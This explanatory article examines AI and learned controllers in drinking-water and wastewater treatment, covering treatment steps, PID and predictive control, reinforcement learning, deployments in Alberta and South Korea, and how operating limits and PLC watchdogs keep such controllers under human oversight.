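# AI control of water treatment and other critical infrastructure: assurance, operator skill and human oversight

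## How a water treatment plant is run and what operators tune

A drinking-water treatment plant takes water from a river, lake or well and makes it safe to drink. In most plants, pumps, valves and chemical feeders have run automatically for decades, but people have decided how much chemical to add, how fast to stir and when to wash a filter. In some plants, a learned controller now makes some of these decisions. A learned controller is software whose rule for choosing process settings comes from fitting data or from trial and error, rather than being written by an engineer.

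Any utility that installs an AI controller has to check whether it is safe, both before switching it on and for as long as it runs. The utility also needs staff who can run the plant when the controller has to be switched off, even though they no longer adjust the process every shift. Airlines, nuclear stations, chemical works and hospitals faced versions of both problems earlier, and some of the best evidence comes from them. How hard each problem is in water treatment depends on what a plant does and what its operators adjust.

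### The treatment steps

Untreated river water carries silt, organic matter and pathogens (microbes that make people ill). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance *Turbidity Through the Treatment Processes* (1999) describes a typical plant that removes particles by coagulation, flocculation, settling and filtration, in that order, and then stores the water. Plants also disinfect the water, usually with chlorine, after filtration and often earlier.

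The smallest particles would take too long to sink by themselves, so operators add a coagulant, typically an aluminium or iron salt. They mix it in hard for a few seconds to make the particles start sticking together. Slow stirring (flocculation) then builds them into larger clumps, or floc. In the settling basin the water moves slowly enough for floc to sink, and sand, anthracite or membrane filters catch most of what is left. The water then sits in a storage tank, which gives chlorine time to disinfect it.

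Turbidity, or cloudiness, is the measurement that matters most from hour to hour. An instrument shines light into the water, measures the light that particles scatter and reports the result in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU).

| Step | Typical measurements | Typical adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Coagulation | Raw-water flow, turbidity, pH, temperature, organic carbon | Coagulant type and dose, acid or alkali dose |
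| Flocculation | Water temperature, floc size | Paddle speed |
| Settling | Turbidity of settled water, sludge depth | Sludge removal, flow through the basin |
| Filtration | Turbidity after each filter, resistance to flow | Filtration rate, timing and flow of washing |
| Disinfection | Chlorine still present (the residual), pH, temperature | Chlorine dose and dosing point |
| Storage | Tank level, chlorine residual | Inlet valves, pumps |

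A bad setting at one step tends to cause problems at the next. According to EPA's *Guidance Manual for Compliance with the Surface Water Treatment Rules* (2020), too little floc forms if the flocculator paddles turn too slowly early on, and the floc shears apart if they turn too fast later. Weak floc drifts out of the settling basin and onto the filters, where it fills the gaps between the grains. The Washington State Department of Health (2025) explains that an unwashed filter eventually reaches breakthrough and releases turbidity and other contaminants into the supply. Operators prevent this by backwashing, or running water backwards through the filter to flush the dirt out. *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) reports that surplus coagulant also clogs the filter membranes at a pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta.

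Too little chlorine leaves live pathogens in the water, while too much reacts with leftover organic matter to form by-products, chiefly trihalomethanes and haloacetic acids, which US rules limit to 0.080 and 0.060 milligrams per litre (mg/L). Some pathogens survive any practical dose. According to *Jar Testing* (2019), a training guide from the Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ, four minutes with 1 mg/L of free chlorine kills almost all known waterborne viruses, but the parasite *Cryptosporidium* remains infective after half an hour at 25 mg/L. The plant has to remove it physically, which depends heavily on the coagulant. *Controlling Cryptosporidium oocysts using conventional treatment* (Dugan, 2001) reports fourteen pilot-scale tests using raw water with about a million of the parasites per litre. According to TCEQ's summary, filters removed *Cryptosporidium* 150 times more effectively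 when coagulation upstream was at its best.

*Cryptosporidium Outbreak (Water Treatment Failure)* (Jameson, Hung and colleagues, 2008) describes how the water treatment plant in North Battleford, Saskatchewan, lost its settling step in the spring of 2001. On 20 March, staff drained and cleaned the tank in which floc formed and settled. Earlier shutdowns had usually left some old sludge behind to restart the process. This time, particles did not settle after the restart. Operators raised the coagulant and polymer doses, which would have been the right response to an ordinary problem but could not correct this fault. Water sometimes left the tank cloudier than it had entered. Particles soon broke through the filters, and water from washing the filters went into the supply instead of to waste. The plant kept running every day until 25 April. An estimated 5,800 to 7,100 people fell ill, including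 travellers passing through the town of about 15,000.

### Layers of control

Sensors, pumps and valves form the bottom layer of a plant's control system. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) form the layer above. These are rugged industrial computers that read the sensors and drive the equipment according to a program an engineer wrote. PLCs commonly hold interlocks, simple rules that stop equipment or block an action in a dangerous condition. The next layer is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which staff use to monitor and control the plant. In EPA's description, a central computer gathers readings from field units, displays and stores them, and sends instructions back, some automatically and some on an operator's command.

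The operator works at the top, watching trends, taking samples and choosing setpoints. A setpoint is a controller's target value, such as a chlorine residual of 1.0 mg/L. Liu's research group connected its learning software to the Drayton Valley PLC through a separate computer. The software did roughly what an operator does, reading the plant's instruments and writing new values for the coagulant dose.

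### PID control

Below the operator, the usual way to hold a setpoint is PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). The controller repeatedly computes

u = Kp·e + Ki∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where e is the error (setpoint minus measurement), u is the controller's output, and Kp, Ki and Kd are gains, fixed numbers that set how strongly each term counts.

Suppose a chlorine loop has a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L, and u is the flow, in millilitres per minute, that the chlorine pump delivers above its normal rate. Over the past ten minutes, the measured residual has risen steadily from 0.7 to 0.8 mg/L, so the error has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2 mg/L.

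- The proportional term responds to the present error. With Kp = 50 it contributes 50 × 0.2 = 10 mL/min. Used alone it would never quite close the gap, because the extra flow would vanish along with the error.
- The integral term responds to accumulated error, here an average of 0.25 mg/L over ten minutes, or 2.5. With Ki = 2 it contributes 5 mL/min. It keeps growing until the error is gone, and then holds the extra flow in place.
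- The derivative term responds to the trend. The error is falling by 0.01 mg/L per minute, so with Kd = 100 it contributes −1 mL/min, a slight brake against overshoot.

The pump therefore runs 14 mL/min above its normal rate. If the gains are too high, the residual swings above and below the target, and if they are too low, the loop responds too slowly to changes in the water. Tuning the gains does not correct sensor errors. If a dirty chlorine analyser reads 0.2 mg/L low, the loop will settle with 1.2 mg/L in the water while the screen shows the target of 1.0 mg/L.

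### Three jobs that people call tuning

Control engineers usually use "tuning" to mean setting a controller's gains, which affect how a loop follows its target but not whether the target is sensible. Technicians typically tune a loop when they commission it and do so again only if it performs poorly.

Operators tune a plant by choosing setpoints and doses. This takes knowledge of the source water and of how one step affects the next, and it never ends because the water keeps changing. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), who worked with data from more than a year of plant operation, note that operators typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day but can adjust mixing speed continuously.

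Scheduling covers the timing of tasks such as backwashing and sludge removal. Many plants, including the main one at Drayton Valley, backwash at fixed intervals. Liu points out that in winter, when the river is clear, the plant washes filters that don't need it, and during spring melt it may wash them too late. Cold water is more viscous and lifts the filter bed further at the same flow, so the State of Oregon advises operators to raise the backwash flow as the water warms and lower it as the water cools.

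Learned controllers in water plants mostly take over doses, setpoints and schedules. The PID loops underneath can stay as they were.

### From jar test to feed rate

No formula gives the right coagulant dose for every river in every season, so operators find it by jar testing, in which they treat small samples of raw water with different doses and compare the results. *Jar Testing Procedures and Materials* (Schott, 2022), by an engineer at California's drinking-water regulator, describes one version. The operator fills a row of one-litre beakers, adds a different dose to each, and stirs them at 200 revolutions per minute for 20 to 30 seconds to spread the chemical, then at 20–30 revolutions per minute for five minutes so that floc can grow. The operator uses a syringe to push a little water from each jar through a fine filter, then measures the filtered water's turbidity and how much ultraviolet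 light it absorbs, which indicates dissolved organic matter. After the jars have settled for 25 minutes, the operator takes a last turbidity reading from each. Testing four jars takes about 35 minutes.

A jar test has to simulate conditions in the full-scale plant accurately. LASNTG's *Coagulation Workshop* (2024), a course for Irish local-authority staff, treats this as a basic requirement, and TCEQ complains that operators often learn a classroom procedure and never adapt it to their own mixers and basins. Done properly, the test seems to work well. Schott (2020), in *Jar Testing Made Easy*, reports that more than 1,400 jar tests for 37 California plants accurately predicted full-scale results. The method is his own, though the range of plants counts in its favour. He reckons that operators need about 100 hours of practice to build skill and confidence, and then at least one set of tests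 a week, in calm conditions, to keep them.

Suppose the best jar had 30 mg/L of alum (aluminium sulphate). The operator must then convert that dose to a pump setting. An exercise in TCEQ's *Establishing Appropriate Chemical Feed Rates for a Public Water System* (2019) gives realistic numbers: the plant treats 1,000 US gallons a minute, and its liquid alum is 1.34 times as dense as water and contains 50% dry alum by weight.

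1. Water flow: 1,000 gal/min × 3.785 L/gal = 3,785 L/min.
2. Dry alum needed: 3,785 L/min × 30 mg/L = 113,550 mg/min, or about 113.6 g/min.
3. Dry alum in each millilitre of liquid: 1.34 g × 0.50 = 0.67 g.
4. Feed rate: 113.6 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 170 mL/min.

Some plants define dose by volume of liquid product, in which case 30 parts per million is only 114 mL/min. An operator who measured the jar dose as dry alum but used the volume formula for the pump would underdose the plant by a third. TCEQ therefore insists on the same method for both calculations.

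Operators rarely use the jar-test dose unchanged. At Drayton Valley, Liu writes, they tend to add a margin to be sure of meeting the standard. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes a similar mix of laboratory test, reference table and personal judgement at K-water, South Korea's state water company, and says responding to a sudden change in the water takes over 30 minutes. Shin was presenting the AI meant to replace that routine, but the figure is consistent with the length of a jar test.

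### Why the process is hard to tune

Delay is the biggest difficulty. When Liu's group raised the coagulant feed at the pilot plant from zero to 10 mL/min, the organic-carbon reading in the filtered water did not change for about 30 minutes and took around three hours to level off. Membrane clogging from too much coagulant can take days to appear, and Janjua and colleagues estimate that filters lose efficiency over months. A conventional plant with a large settling basin may respond more slowly than the pilot did. An operator who sees no improvement after ten minutes and raises the dose again will overshoot, and so will a PID loop whose integral term keeps growing while the first correction is still passing through the tanks.

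Source water changes with the seasons, so a chemical dose that worked in February may be wrong in May. Janjua and colleagues describe a river that is cold and clear under ice in winter, then turns cloudy and rich in organic matter when the snow melts and again after heavy summer rain. In 2021 the incoming water at Drayton Valley ranged from about 3 °C in winter to 24 °C in July.

Dirt and moisture build up on sensors and make the readings noisy until someone cleans them. Cleaning then changes the signal even though the water has not changed. At the pilot plant, the pH, turbidity and organic-carbon sensors also produce a value only every five minutes.

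The meaning of a reading also depends on the operating mode. The pilot plant cycles through standby, 20 minutes of production, a 90-second backwash, draining and a short second production run, about 34 times a day. During a backwash, water flows in reverse and the range of valid readings changes. Software that treated backwash data as production data would report false faults or miss real ones.

Finally, the settings interact. The right coagulant dose depends on mixing speed, and adding acid to improve coagulation can interfere with disinfection and corrosion control downstream. EPA cautions that a plant set up to satisfy one rule may not satisfy the others.

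### Assurance and good average performance

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, based on evidence that other people can check. Good average performance in the past doesn't justify that confidence by itself, because an average weights each condition by how often it occurred. A rare storm or a botched restart barely affects the average, even though people get hurt during such events.

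Averages are reasonable for regulating chlorine by-products, where the worry is mainly years of exposure. US regulators use a running average of four quarters, so a site with trihalomethane results of 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.15 mg/L complies with the 0.080 limit at an average of 0.0675. Because this average can hide a recent rise, a separate check counts the latest quarter twice. Here it gives (0.04 + 0.04 + 2 × 0.15) ÷ 4 = 0.095, so the plant must investigate. Averages are less suitable for pathogens, because a single glass of contaminated water can make someone ill.

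The US limit for turbidity is therefore stricter. Each month, 95 percent of readings must be no higher than 0.3 NTU, and none may exceed 1 NTU. A plant that takes a reading every four hours can still comply if nine of its 180 readings in a 30-day month exceed 0.3 NTU, which amounts to a day and a half of poorer water. Readings of the filters' combined output can also hide one bad filter among several good ones, so larger US plants must record each filter separately every 15 minutes. Turbidity is also only an indirect measure of whether water is safe. Emelko, Maurizio and colleagues compared two pilot plants with similarly low turbidity and found a hundredfold difference in how well they removed *Cryptosporidium*.

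The restart at North Battleford had, in effect, two acceptance criteria. Staff sent water to waste until turbidity fell to 5 NTU and free chlorine reached 2 mg/L, assuming the filters could handle the rest. The plant met both criteria in about three and a half hours, whereas after earlier shutdowns staff had run water to waste for between ten hours and a day and a half. Both readings were accurate, but neither showed whether floc was settling. Assurance would have required evidence that it was, such as several hours of water leaving the tank clearer than it went in, and a reason to expect the same the next morning.

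## What the AI takes over, and in which plants

How much evidence a utility needs before it installs an AI controller depends on what the software can do unsupervised. A program that suggests a coagulant dose does no harm until somebody acts on it, but one that writes the dose into the control system can harm water quality while the operator is away. Product descriptions use "autonomous" loosely, so it is safer to classify systems by what happens if the operator does nothing.

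### Four degrees of automation

| Degree | What the AI does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Displays a dose or setpoint, which the operator enters by hand | Nothing changes |
| Approval | Prepares a change and sends it to the controls once the operator accepts | Nothing changes |
| Control within limits | Changes setpoints alone, inside operating limits | The setpoint changes and the existing controls follow it |
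| Direct drive | Commands pumps, valves or mixers itself | The equipment moves |

Operating limits are the ranges and rates of change that plant staff set for the software. A single company may sell software with more than one degree of control. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes Basetwo, a Toronto firm whose software advises factory engineers on temperature, pressure and other settings. The firm is now working on a version that controls the equipment directly.

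The boundaries are harder to draw in practice. A system whose operator accepts every recommendation for a year still belongs under approval, because the dose wouldn't change without the operator. If a turbidity sensor fails at 3 a.m., a system that needs approval keeps the last accepted dose until someone approves a new one, while one that acts alone adjusts the dose to the false reading, within its limits. But a year of acceptances doesn't show that anyone checked the recommendations, because the log would be the same if the operator had approved them without looking. Only the operator's response to a bad recommendation would show the difference. Unless staff have caught bad recommendations, a utility would do better to assess the system as though it acted alone.

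The degree of automation is also a poor guide to risk unless the limits on the software are known. Software that can change a dose on its own, but only between 29 and 31 mg/L, has less influence over the water than advisory software that suggests doses from 20 to 50 mg/L if operators always accept its suggestions.

The difference between control within limits and direct drive can also be small. If the setpoint is a feed rate in millilitres per minute, software that writes it is practically commanding the pump, but the setpoint still goes through the plant's own controller, which can reject it.

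Some plants give AI different degrees of control over different tasks. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes AI that operates equipment, for example by turning pumps on and off, alongside an energy-management system that suggests operating plans. The degree of control can also change over time. RLCore, the Edmonton company whose software runs at Drayton Valley, advertises "incremental autonomy", which operators can extend as they come to trust the software.

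### Predicting the dose from past data

The simplest learned controllers predict a suitable dose from records of earlier water and earlier doses. Shin sets out how K-water's system does this for coagulant:

1. Sensors measure the raw water's temperature, pH, turbidity and electrical conductivity.
2. The software sorts the water into one of ten types. Examples include normal water, high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae.
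3. A regression model for that type, meaning a formula fitted to past data, predicts the dose.
4. The dosing equipment applies it, and the software monitors the water and corrects the dose.

An invented example shows why the sorting matters. Suppose the formula for normal water is

dose (mg/L) = 12 + 0.8 × turbidity − 0.2 × temperature

Suppose the formula for normal water is 12 + 0.8 × turbidity − 0.2 × temperature. At 10 NTU and 15 °C it gives 12 + 8 − 3 = 17 mg/L. After a storm the river reaches 200 NTU, and the same formula gives 169 mg/L, which is absurdly high. A formula fitted only to storm water might be 30 + 0.1 × turbidity − 0.2 × temperature, which gives 47 mg/L. Sorting the water first lets each formula stay simple, but if the software mistook this storm water for normal water, it would calculate more than three times the right dose.

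K-water's models learn from one to three years of data and recalculate every one to five minutes. If operators habitually added a margin to the jar-test result, a model fitted to their doses will add it too. The next flood may also be worse than any in three years of records. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of US utilities published in 2023, cites the water engineer Walski's point that AI models assume the past predicts the future, and that many situations in a water system will never have appeared in the training data.

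### Model predictive control

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model to forecast the effects of several possible plans, carries out only the first action of the best plan, then measures the plant and repeats the process. The model may come from physics or from data, so MPC counts as a learned controller only when the model or the rule for choosing a plan is learned from data.

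Suppose a storm tank can hold 1,000 cubic metres and now contains 600. The forecast inflow over the next three ten-minute intervals is 100, 400 and 500 cubic metres, and a pump can remove 200 in each.

- A simple rule checks the level at the start of each interval and runs the pump if the tank holds at least 800. The pump stays off for the first two intervals, and the tank reaches 700 and then overflows by 100. The pump runs in the third, but another 300 spills. The total is 400 cubic metres.
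- MPC compares the eight possible on-off sequences. Only one avoids a spill, which is to run the pump throughout, taking the level to 500, 700 and finally 1,000. The controller starts the pump, waits ten minutes and repeats the calculation with a new level and a new forecast.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, built an MPC system of this kind for a simulated sewer network in eastern China, with seven pumps at two stations. Across ten storms, it cut flooding and sewer overflow by 79% to 95% compared with the existing level-triggered rules. The researchers wanted a near-ideal benchmark, so they gave the controller perfect rain forecasts, readings from every point in the network and unlimited computing time. Each decision took more than 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes), although the controller was supposed to make one every ten minutes.

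The forecast also has to extend further ahead than the process delay. A 30-minute forecast suits a storm sewer but would be nearly useless for dosing coagulant at the Drayton Valley pilot plant, where a new dose takes about 30 minutes to show any effect.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions bring the most long-run reward by acting and observing the results. Four terms describe the method:

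- The **state** is what the software knows about the plant now, such as turbidity, temperature, organic carbon and membrane pressure.
- An **action** is a change it can make, such as raising the coagulant dose by 1 mg/L.
- The **reward** is a score for the result of each step. Designers might subtract points for chemical cost and many more for cloudy water.
- The **value** of a state is the total reward that the software expects from there onwards.

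According to RL Core's *Deployment & Integration*, plant operators specify the sensor signals that the AI agent reads, the settings it may write, its operating limits and its reward.

Later rewards usually count for less. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, who worked with data from the Drayton Valley pilot, use the standard formula for the discounted total, or return:

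G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose cutting the coagulant gains 2 points now but loses 1 point in each of the next five steps because the water gets worse. With γ = 0.9 the return is 2 − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59) = −1.69. An agent that had learned the value would therefore not make the cut, even though the immediate reward favors it.

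The agent doesn't have to wait for the whole future to unfold before it learns. A common rule updates its estimate of the value, V, after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this rule, s is the old state, s′ is the new one, and α (alpha) sets the speed of learning. If the old estimate is −10, the reward is −1 and the new state's estimated value is −8, the better-informed estimate is −1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −8.2. With α = 0.1, the agent moves a tenth of the way towards it, from −10 to −9.82. Over thousands of steps the estimates improve, and the agent increasingly picks actions that lead to high-value states.

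The designers' choices of discount factor γ and reward matter a great deal in water treatment. With five-minute steps, γ = 0.9 gives most of the weight to roughly the next 50 minutes, but surplus coagulant can take days to clog a membrane. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the 50 minutes to about three and a half days. An agent rewarded only for low turbidity and low chemical cost isn't rewarded for preserving *Cryptosporidium* removal when turbidity doesn't reflect it.

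An agent that learns by trial also needs somewhere to make mistakes. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* (Yunus, Jalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on a digital twin, a computer model calibrated to a particular plant. The agent used 2.7 years of simulated operation to learn how to increase biogas output from sewage sludge.

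Drayton Valley has no such simulator. Coblin and colleagues tried to build a substitute from sensor records, which cover 480 channels at one reading per second. Their program finds the moments in the log most similar to the plant's present condition and assumes that what happened next will happen again. For membrane pressure, it produced realistic sequences 30,000 steps long, while the neural networks they tried tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. Results for other sensors were less accurate. The agent in this study only predicted sensor readings, so the work supports better tuning of learning software but doesn't test control of the plant.

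RL Core's commercial product also starts with historical data. It has a "warm-up phase" on a year or two of plant records and then keeps learning in operation, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Martha White, a co-founder, says the software doesn't learn directly when an operator overrides it, but picks up operators' habits indirectly from the choices in the historical data.

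### Language models in water operations

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and generate new text. An agent built on one can read a weather warning or a manual and then use other software. Unlike a dosing regression, it has no formula fitted to the plant's own coagulant records, and unlike a reinforcement learning agent, it doesn't ordinarily learn from rewards based on the plant's sensor readings. White told Hemmadi that RL Core's models need much less data and power than generative AI and tend not to hallucinate.

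In 2026 language models entered water operations mostly to explain information. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'* (2026) describes a project to add them to K-water's existing system, where they will explain the AI's dosing recommendations in ordinary language and find passages in manuals. Existing models still calculate the doses. *WaterRAG* answers technical questions about wastewater using a library of 7,637 studies and 11 engineering references. It answered 80.5% of its test questions correctly, compared with 64.9% for GPT-4.1 alone. That accuracy is useful in a reference tool but far too low for setting doses unchecked.

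Tian and colleagues went further in simulation, testing two language-model agents on the same sewers as their MPC benchmark. One agent converts official rain warnings into rainfall estimates. The other decides whether to start pumps early, and which ones. Ordinary code applies this advice no earlier than an hour before forecast rain, and only if rainfall is rising or water levels are high. Otherwise the existing pump rules apply. The agents cut flooding and overflow by 69% to 91%, slightly less than MPC did, using measurements from only 13 locations.

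The weakness was that control performance changed when the researchers replaced terms in the agents' instructions with near-synonyms, a problem a PID loop can't have. Even for the steadiest of four language models, the standard deviation across rewordings was 4.8% of the average.

Other designs keep the language model a step further from the equipment. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), language-model agents turn information about a community into targets such as tank levels and pressure ranges, and a separately trained controller runs the water network in simulation. *WaterAdmin* argues that language models respond too slowly for direct real-time control. Tian and colleagues report responses in under 50 milliseconds, so the objection doesn't apply to every system, and a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for coagulation. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant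 Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose using a language model to plan recovery from faults in process plants, with an external program checking every proposal before it takes effect. It seems right to trust the program over the language model, provided that its checks cover the hazard in question.

### Drayton Valley and Edmonton

The best-known reinforcement learning project in drinking water began as a small pilot plant inside a larger treatment plant. The pilot was running in Drayton Valley by October 2020, with the town and an engineering company as partners, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020). Two of the researchers, Martha White and Adam White, later co-founded RL Core.

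According to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the software now adjusts coagulant setpoints by itself, within limits that operators manage. Hemmadi reports that it also changes how often the plant washes its filters, and that it runs on servers on site.

Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical used and 15% less water wasted in backwashing as the main results. It calls the project a pilot, and does not say how long the comparison lasted or how the partners allowed for changes in the river. A year in which the water was easier to treat would also lower the dose. RL Core compares its agent with operators' dosing in 2025 and says the average response time fell from 12 hours to one hour. The company calls this a 95% reduction, but the two figures give 92%.

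The company's other prominent customer is EPCOR, a utility that runs a large wastewater plant in Edmonton. The agent there controls scrubbers, which wash hydrogen sulphide, a toxic and foul-smelling gas, out of the air. RL Core's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* says that the software adjusts acidity, water flow and a measure of the scrubbing liquid's oxidising strength. Chemical spending fell by about 25%, or $75,000 a year, which implies an original annual bill of roughly $300,000. Removal efficiency stayed above 90%. Water Equipment Registry, a third-party listing, gives a median of 90.2%, up from about 81% under the plant's standard procedures.

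Elsewhere RL Core claims a 47% reduction in scrubber chemicals at EPCOR. The company doesn't explain why the two figures differ. They may cover different periods, and cost and quantity can fall by different amounts when a plant uses several chemicals. The smaller figure comes with more detail, so it is the better one to use. Both figures concern air treatment at a sewage works and provide little evidence about disinfecting a town's drinking water.

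### K-water and KICT in South Korea

K-water has automated far more of the process. Its pilot at Hwaseong ran from January 2021 to April 2022, at a plant that can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. Shin lists what the software reads and sets there:

| Process | Examples of what the AI reads | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Flow in and out, level in the treated-water tank | Inlet valve openings |
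| Coagulation | Raw-water flow, turbidity, temperature | Coagulant dose |
| Flocculation | Water temperature, mixing intensity | Paddle speed |
| Disinfection | Chlorine residual, temperature | Chlorine dose |
| Settling | Raw-water turbidity, chemical dose | Sludge-collector schedule |
| Filtration, including activated carbon | Flow, water levels, electricity tariff | Filter schedule |
| Ozone treatment | Ozone concentration, retention time | Ozone dose |

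The filtration row unexpectedly includes the electricity tariff. Moving filter operation to hours when electricity is cheap is sensible when all the filters are clean, but it lets the price of electricity influence how the plant runs its last physical barrier against *Cryptosporidium*.

Delegates from Asian waterworks visited the Hwaseong plant in October 2024. Their training network, A1-HRD (2025), reports that the plant was in full operation with 25 employees. The visitors recorded that the AI calculated chemical doses with minimal human involvement. This is consistent with the AI controlling doses within limits, but K-water also describes the AI switching pumps on and off, which suggests that it drives some equipment directly.

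K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, and in June 2026 MakinaRocks said that 44 plants had it. In the same announcement, the company said that operators have had trouble understanding the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations, which has limited their trust in the system and their use of it. The number of plants where it routinely sets doses without a person may therefore be a good deal lower than 44.

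K-water, which owns the Hwaseong plant, claims to have cut chemical costs there by more than 4% and electricity costs by more than 5%. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports 14% less chemical and 10% less power. K-water's figures are minimums, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict, but K-water's are safer to rely on. Shin puts the total saving across the programme at $6.79 million a year. The budget was $34.6 million, so the system would pay for itself in about five years if running costs were negligible. Nearly half of the saving, $3.15 million, comes from cheaper equipment inspection. Chemicals account for $1.94 million, or about $45,000 per plant.

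The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) has demonstrated a separate system. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that seven AI models predict the coagulant dose every hour. The system tests each prediction in a digital twin before applying it to the real plant. This test may stop some bad doses, but no person approves the doses. If the models and the twin take their turbidity reading from the same faulty sensor, the test will probably miss the error.

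A 12-week official verification found that KICT's system used 6.88% less chemical on average, while treated water stayed at or below 1 NTU. The test was too short to cover every season. The turbidity result is also modest, because 1 NTU is the maximum under US rules, which limit most readings to less than a third of that.

### How many utilities use AI

The 2023 survey is still the most systematic count of AI use, though it is now old. Researchers invited 366 US utilities that each served at least 100,000 people, and 49 gave valid answers. Twelve of those, or 24%, had used some form of AI. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and utilities with no interest in AI may have been less likely to reply.

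Only four of the twelve utilities had used AI in treatment, and two of those had also used it in distribution. None reported a fully integrated application in continuous use. Another 25 utilities said they planned to use AI within five years or might do so. The survey closed before ChatGPT was released, so its figures don't measure adoption in 2026. It also counted every kind of AI, not just AI used for control.

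Individual projects show some progress since then. Amii's *From Research to Reality* counts three water and wastewater plants using RL Core's software in Alberta and British Columbia. Amii is an Alberta research institute where RL Core's founders are fellows. With K-water's 44, that makes 47 plants from two suppliers. Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced what the city calls Korea's first AI plant for a local waterworks, due in 2029, with an expected 5% saving in annual operating costs. In the United States, Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* describes a project to test machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection at full scale. Still, a few dozen plants, most of them belonging to one Korean state company, are limited evidence for conclusions about the industry.

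### The case for automation

Supporters of AI control say it can adjust treatment more often and more quickly than operators can. "People can't sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes," White told WaterWorld. She compares the software to "a very focused operator intern" that does a job nobody has time for. Shin says that when raw water changes suddenly, the AI recalculates within five minutes, while a manual response takes more than 30. Busan's mayor adds that experienced operators are retiring.

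The argument from speed holds for changes in the incoming water. When a storm makes the river cloudy, sensors at the intake detect it at once, and software can raise the dose before the cloudy water reaches the mixers. Quick corrections based on the finished water help much less, because the process delay would make the software overshoot, as an impatient operator does. Much of the gain probably comes from changing the dose every hour or so instead of once a day, which is the interval KICT uses and close to the response time RL Core reports.

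RL Core's founders don't argue for removing the operator. Ganesh Rao, the chief executive, says the world isn't ready for a completely autonomous algorithm. He gives the example of a big football game, when the operator knows that demand will rise but the agent lacks that information. Blue Dot Network makes a stronger claim about the system at Hwaseong, saying that it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". That is hard to reconcile with MakinaRocks' report of operators who don't understand the recommendations. A plant is also most likely to need its operators in a crisis that the training data didn't cover.

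### What the published results measure

Nearly all the published figures concern chemicals, energy, backwash water, labour or money. Two measure the quality of treatment, but KICT gives only an upper limit for turbidity and EPCOR only a median for scrubber efficiency. K-water's yearly savings include $0.25 million from preventing accidents, but Shin attributes that sum to video surveillance of the site, which is unrelated to dosing errors. No deployment has a published rate of dangerous failures. To calculate one, a utility would have to define such a failure, for example a dose that lets poorly treated water past the filters, then count the cases and divide by the hours the AI was in control. It would also need to count the times an operator or an interlock intervened before a failure occurred.

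A saving in chemicals can't stand in for that figure, and may even reflect weaker protection. Operators at Drayton Valley tended to add a safety margin to the jar-test dose. The published 13% cut in coagulant could come from the agent matching the dose more closely to changes in the river, which would give the town the same protection for less money. It could also come from trimming the operators' margin, which would leave the town less protected when a sensor fails or the river changes faster than the model predicts.

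## Operating limits and independent protection

Suppliers and utilities usually answer worries about a learned controller by pointing to its operating limits, such as the ones that operators manage at Drayton Valley. The safety argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Plant staff set the limits.
2. Something the AI can't alter enforces them.
3. Every action inside the limits is safe.
4. Therefore nobody needs to trust the AI itself.

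The argument is valid. If its premises were true, the software could pick doses at random and the town would still get safe water, though it might be expensive. The argument is also attractive because staff would have to understand only a few numbers, not a neural network. With some care, a utility can make the first two premises true, but the third is usually false for a chemical dose.

### How a plant enforces limits

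The simplest method is clipping. If L and H are the lowest and highest permitted doses, the plant's PLC replaces the AI's request with

u = min(max(request, L), H)

A rate limit also caps how fast the dose can change. Suppose the allowed range is 20 to 60 mg/L, the rate limit is 5 mg/L per hour and the current dose is 30 mg/L. If the AI outputs a dose of 75 mg/L, clipping reduces it to 60, and the rate limit allows only 35 in the first hour. The dose would take six hours to reach 60, which gives an operator time to notice.

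The second premise depends on where this check runs. If the limits sit in the same program as the AI, a bad update can break both at once. They are safer in the PLC, in settings the AI's account isn't permitted to change. The PLC also has to handle a frozen AI computer, which may send no requests or keep repeating its last one. Engineers use a watchdog timer for this. The AI's computer must send a changing signal every few seconds, and the PLC switches to the fallback if that signal stops. Pump size can also enforce a ceiling, because no software can make a small metering pump deliver more than it does at full stroke.

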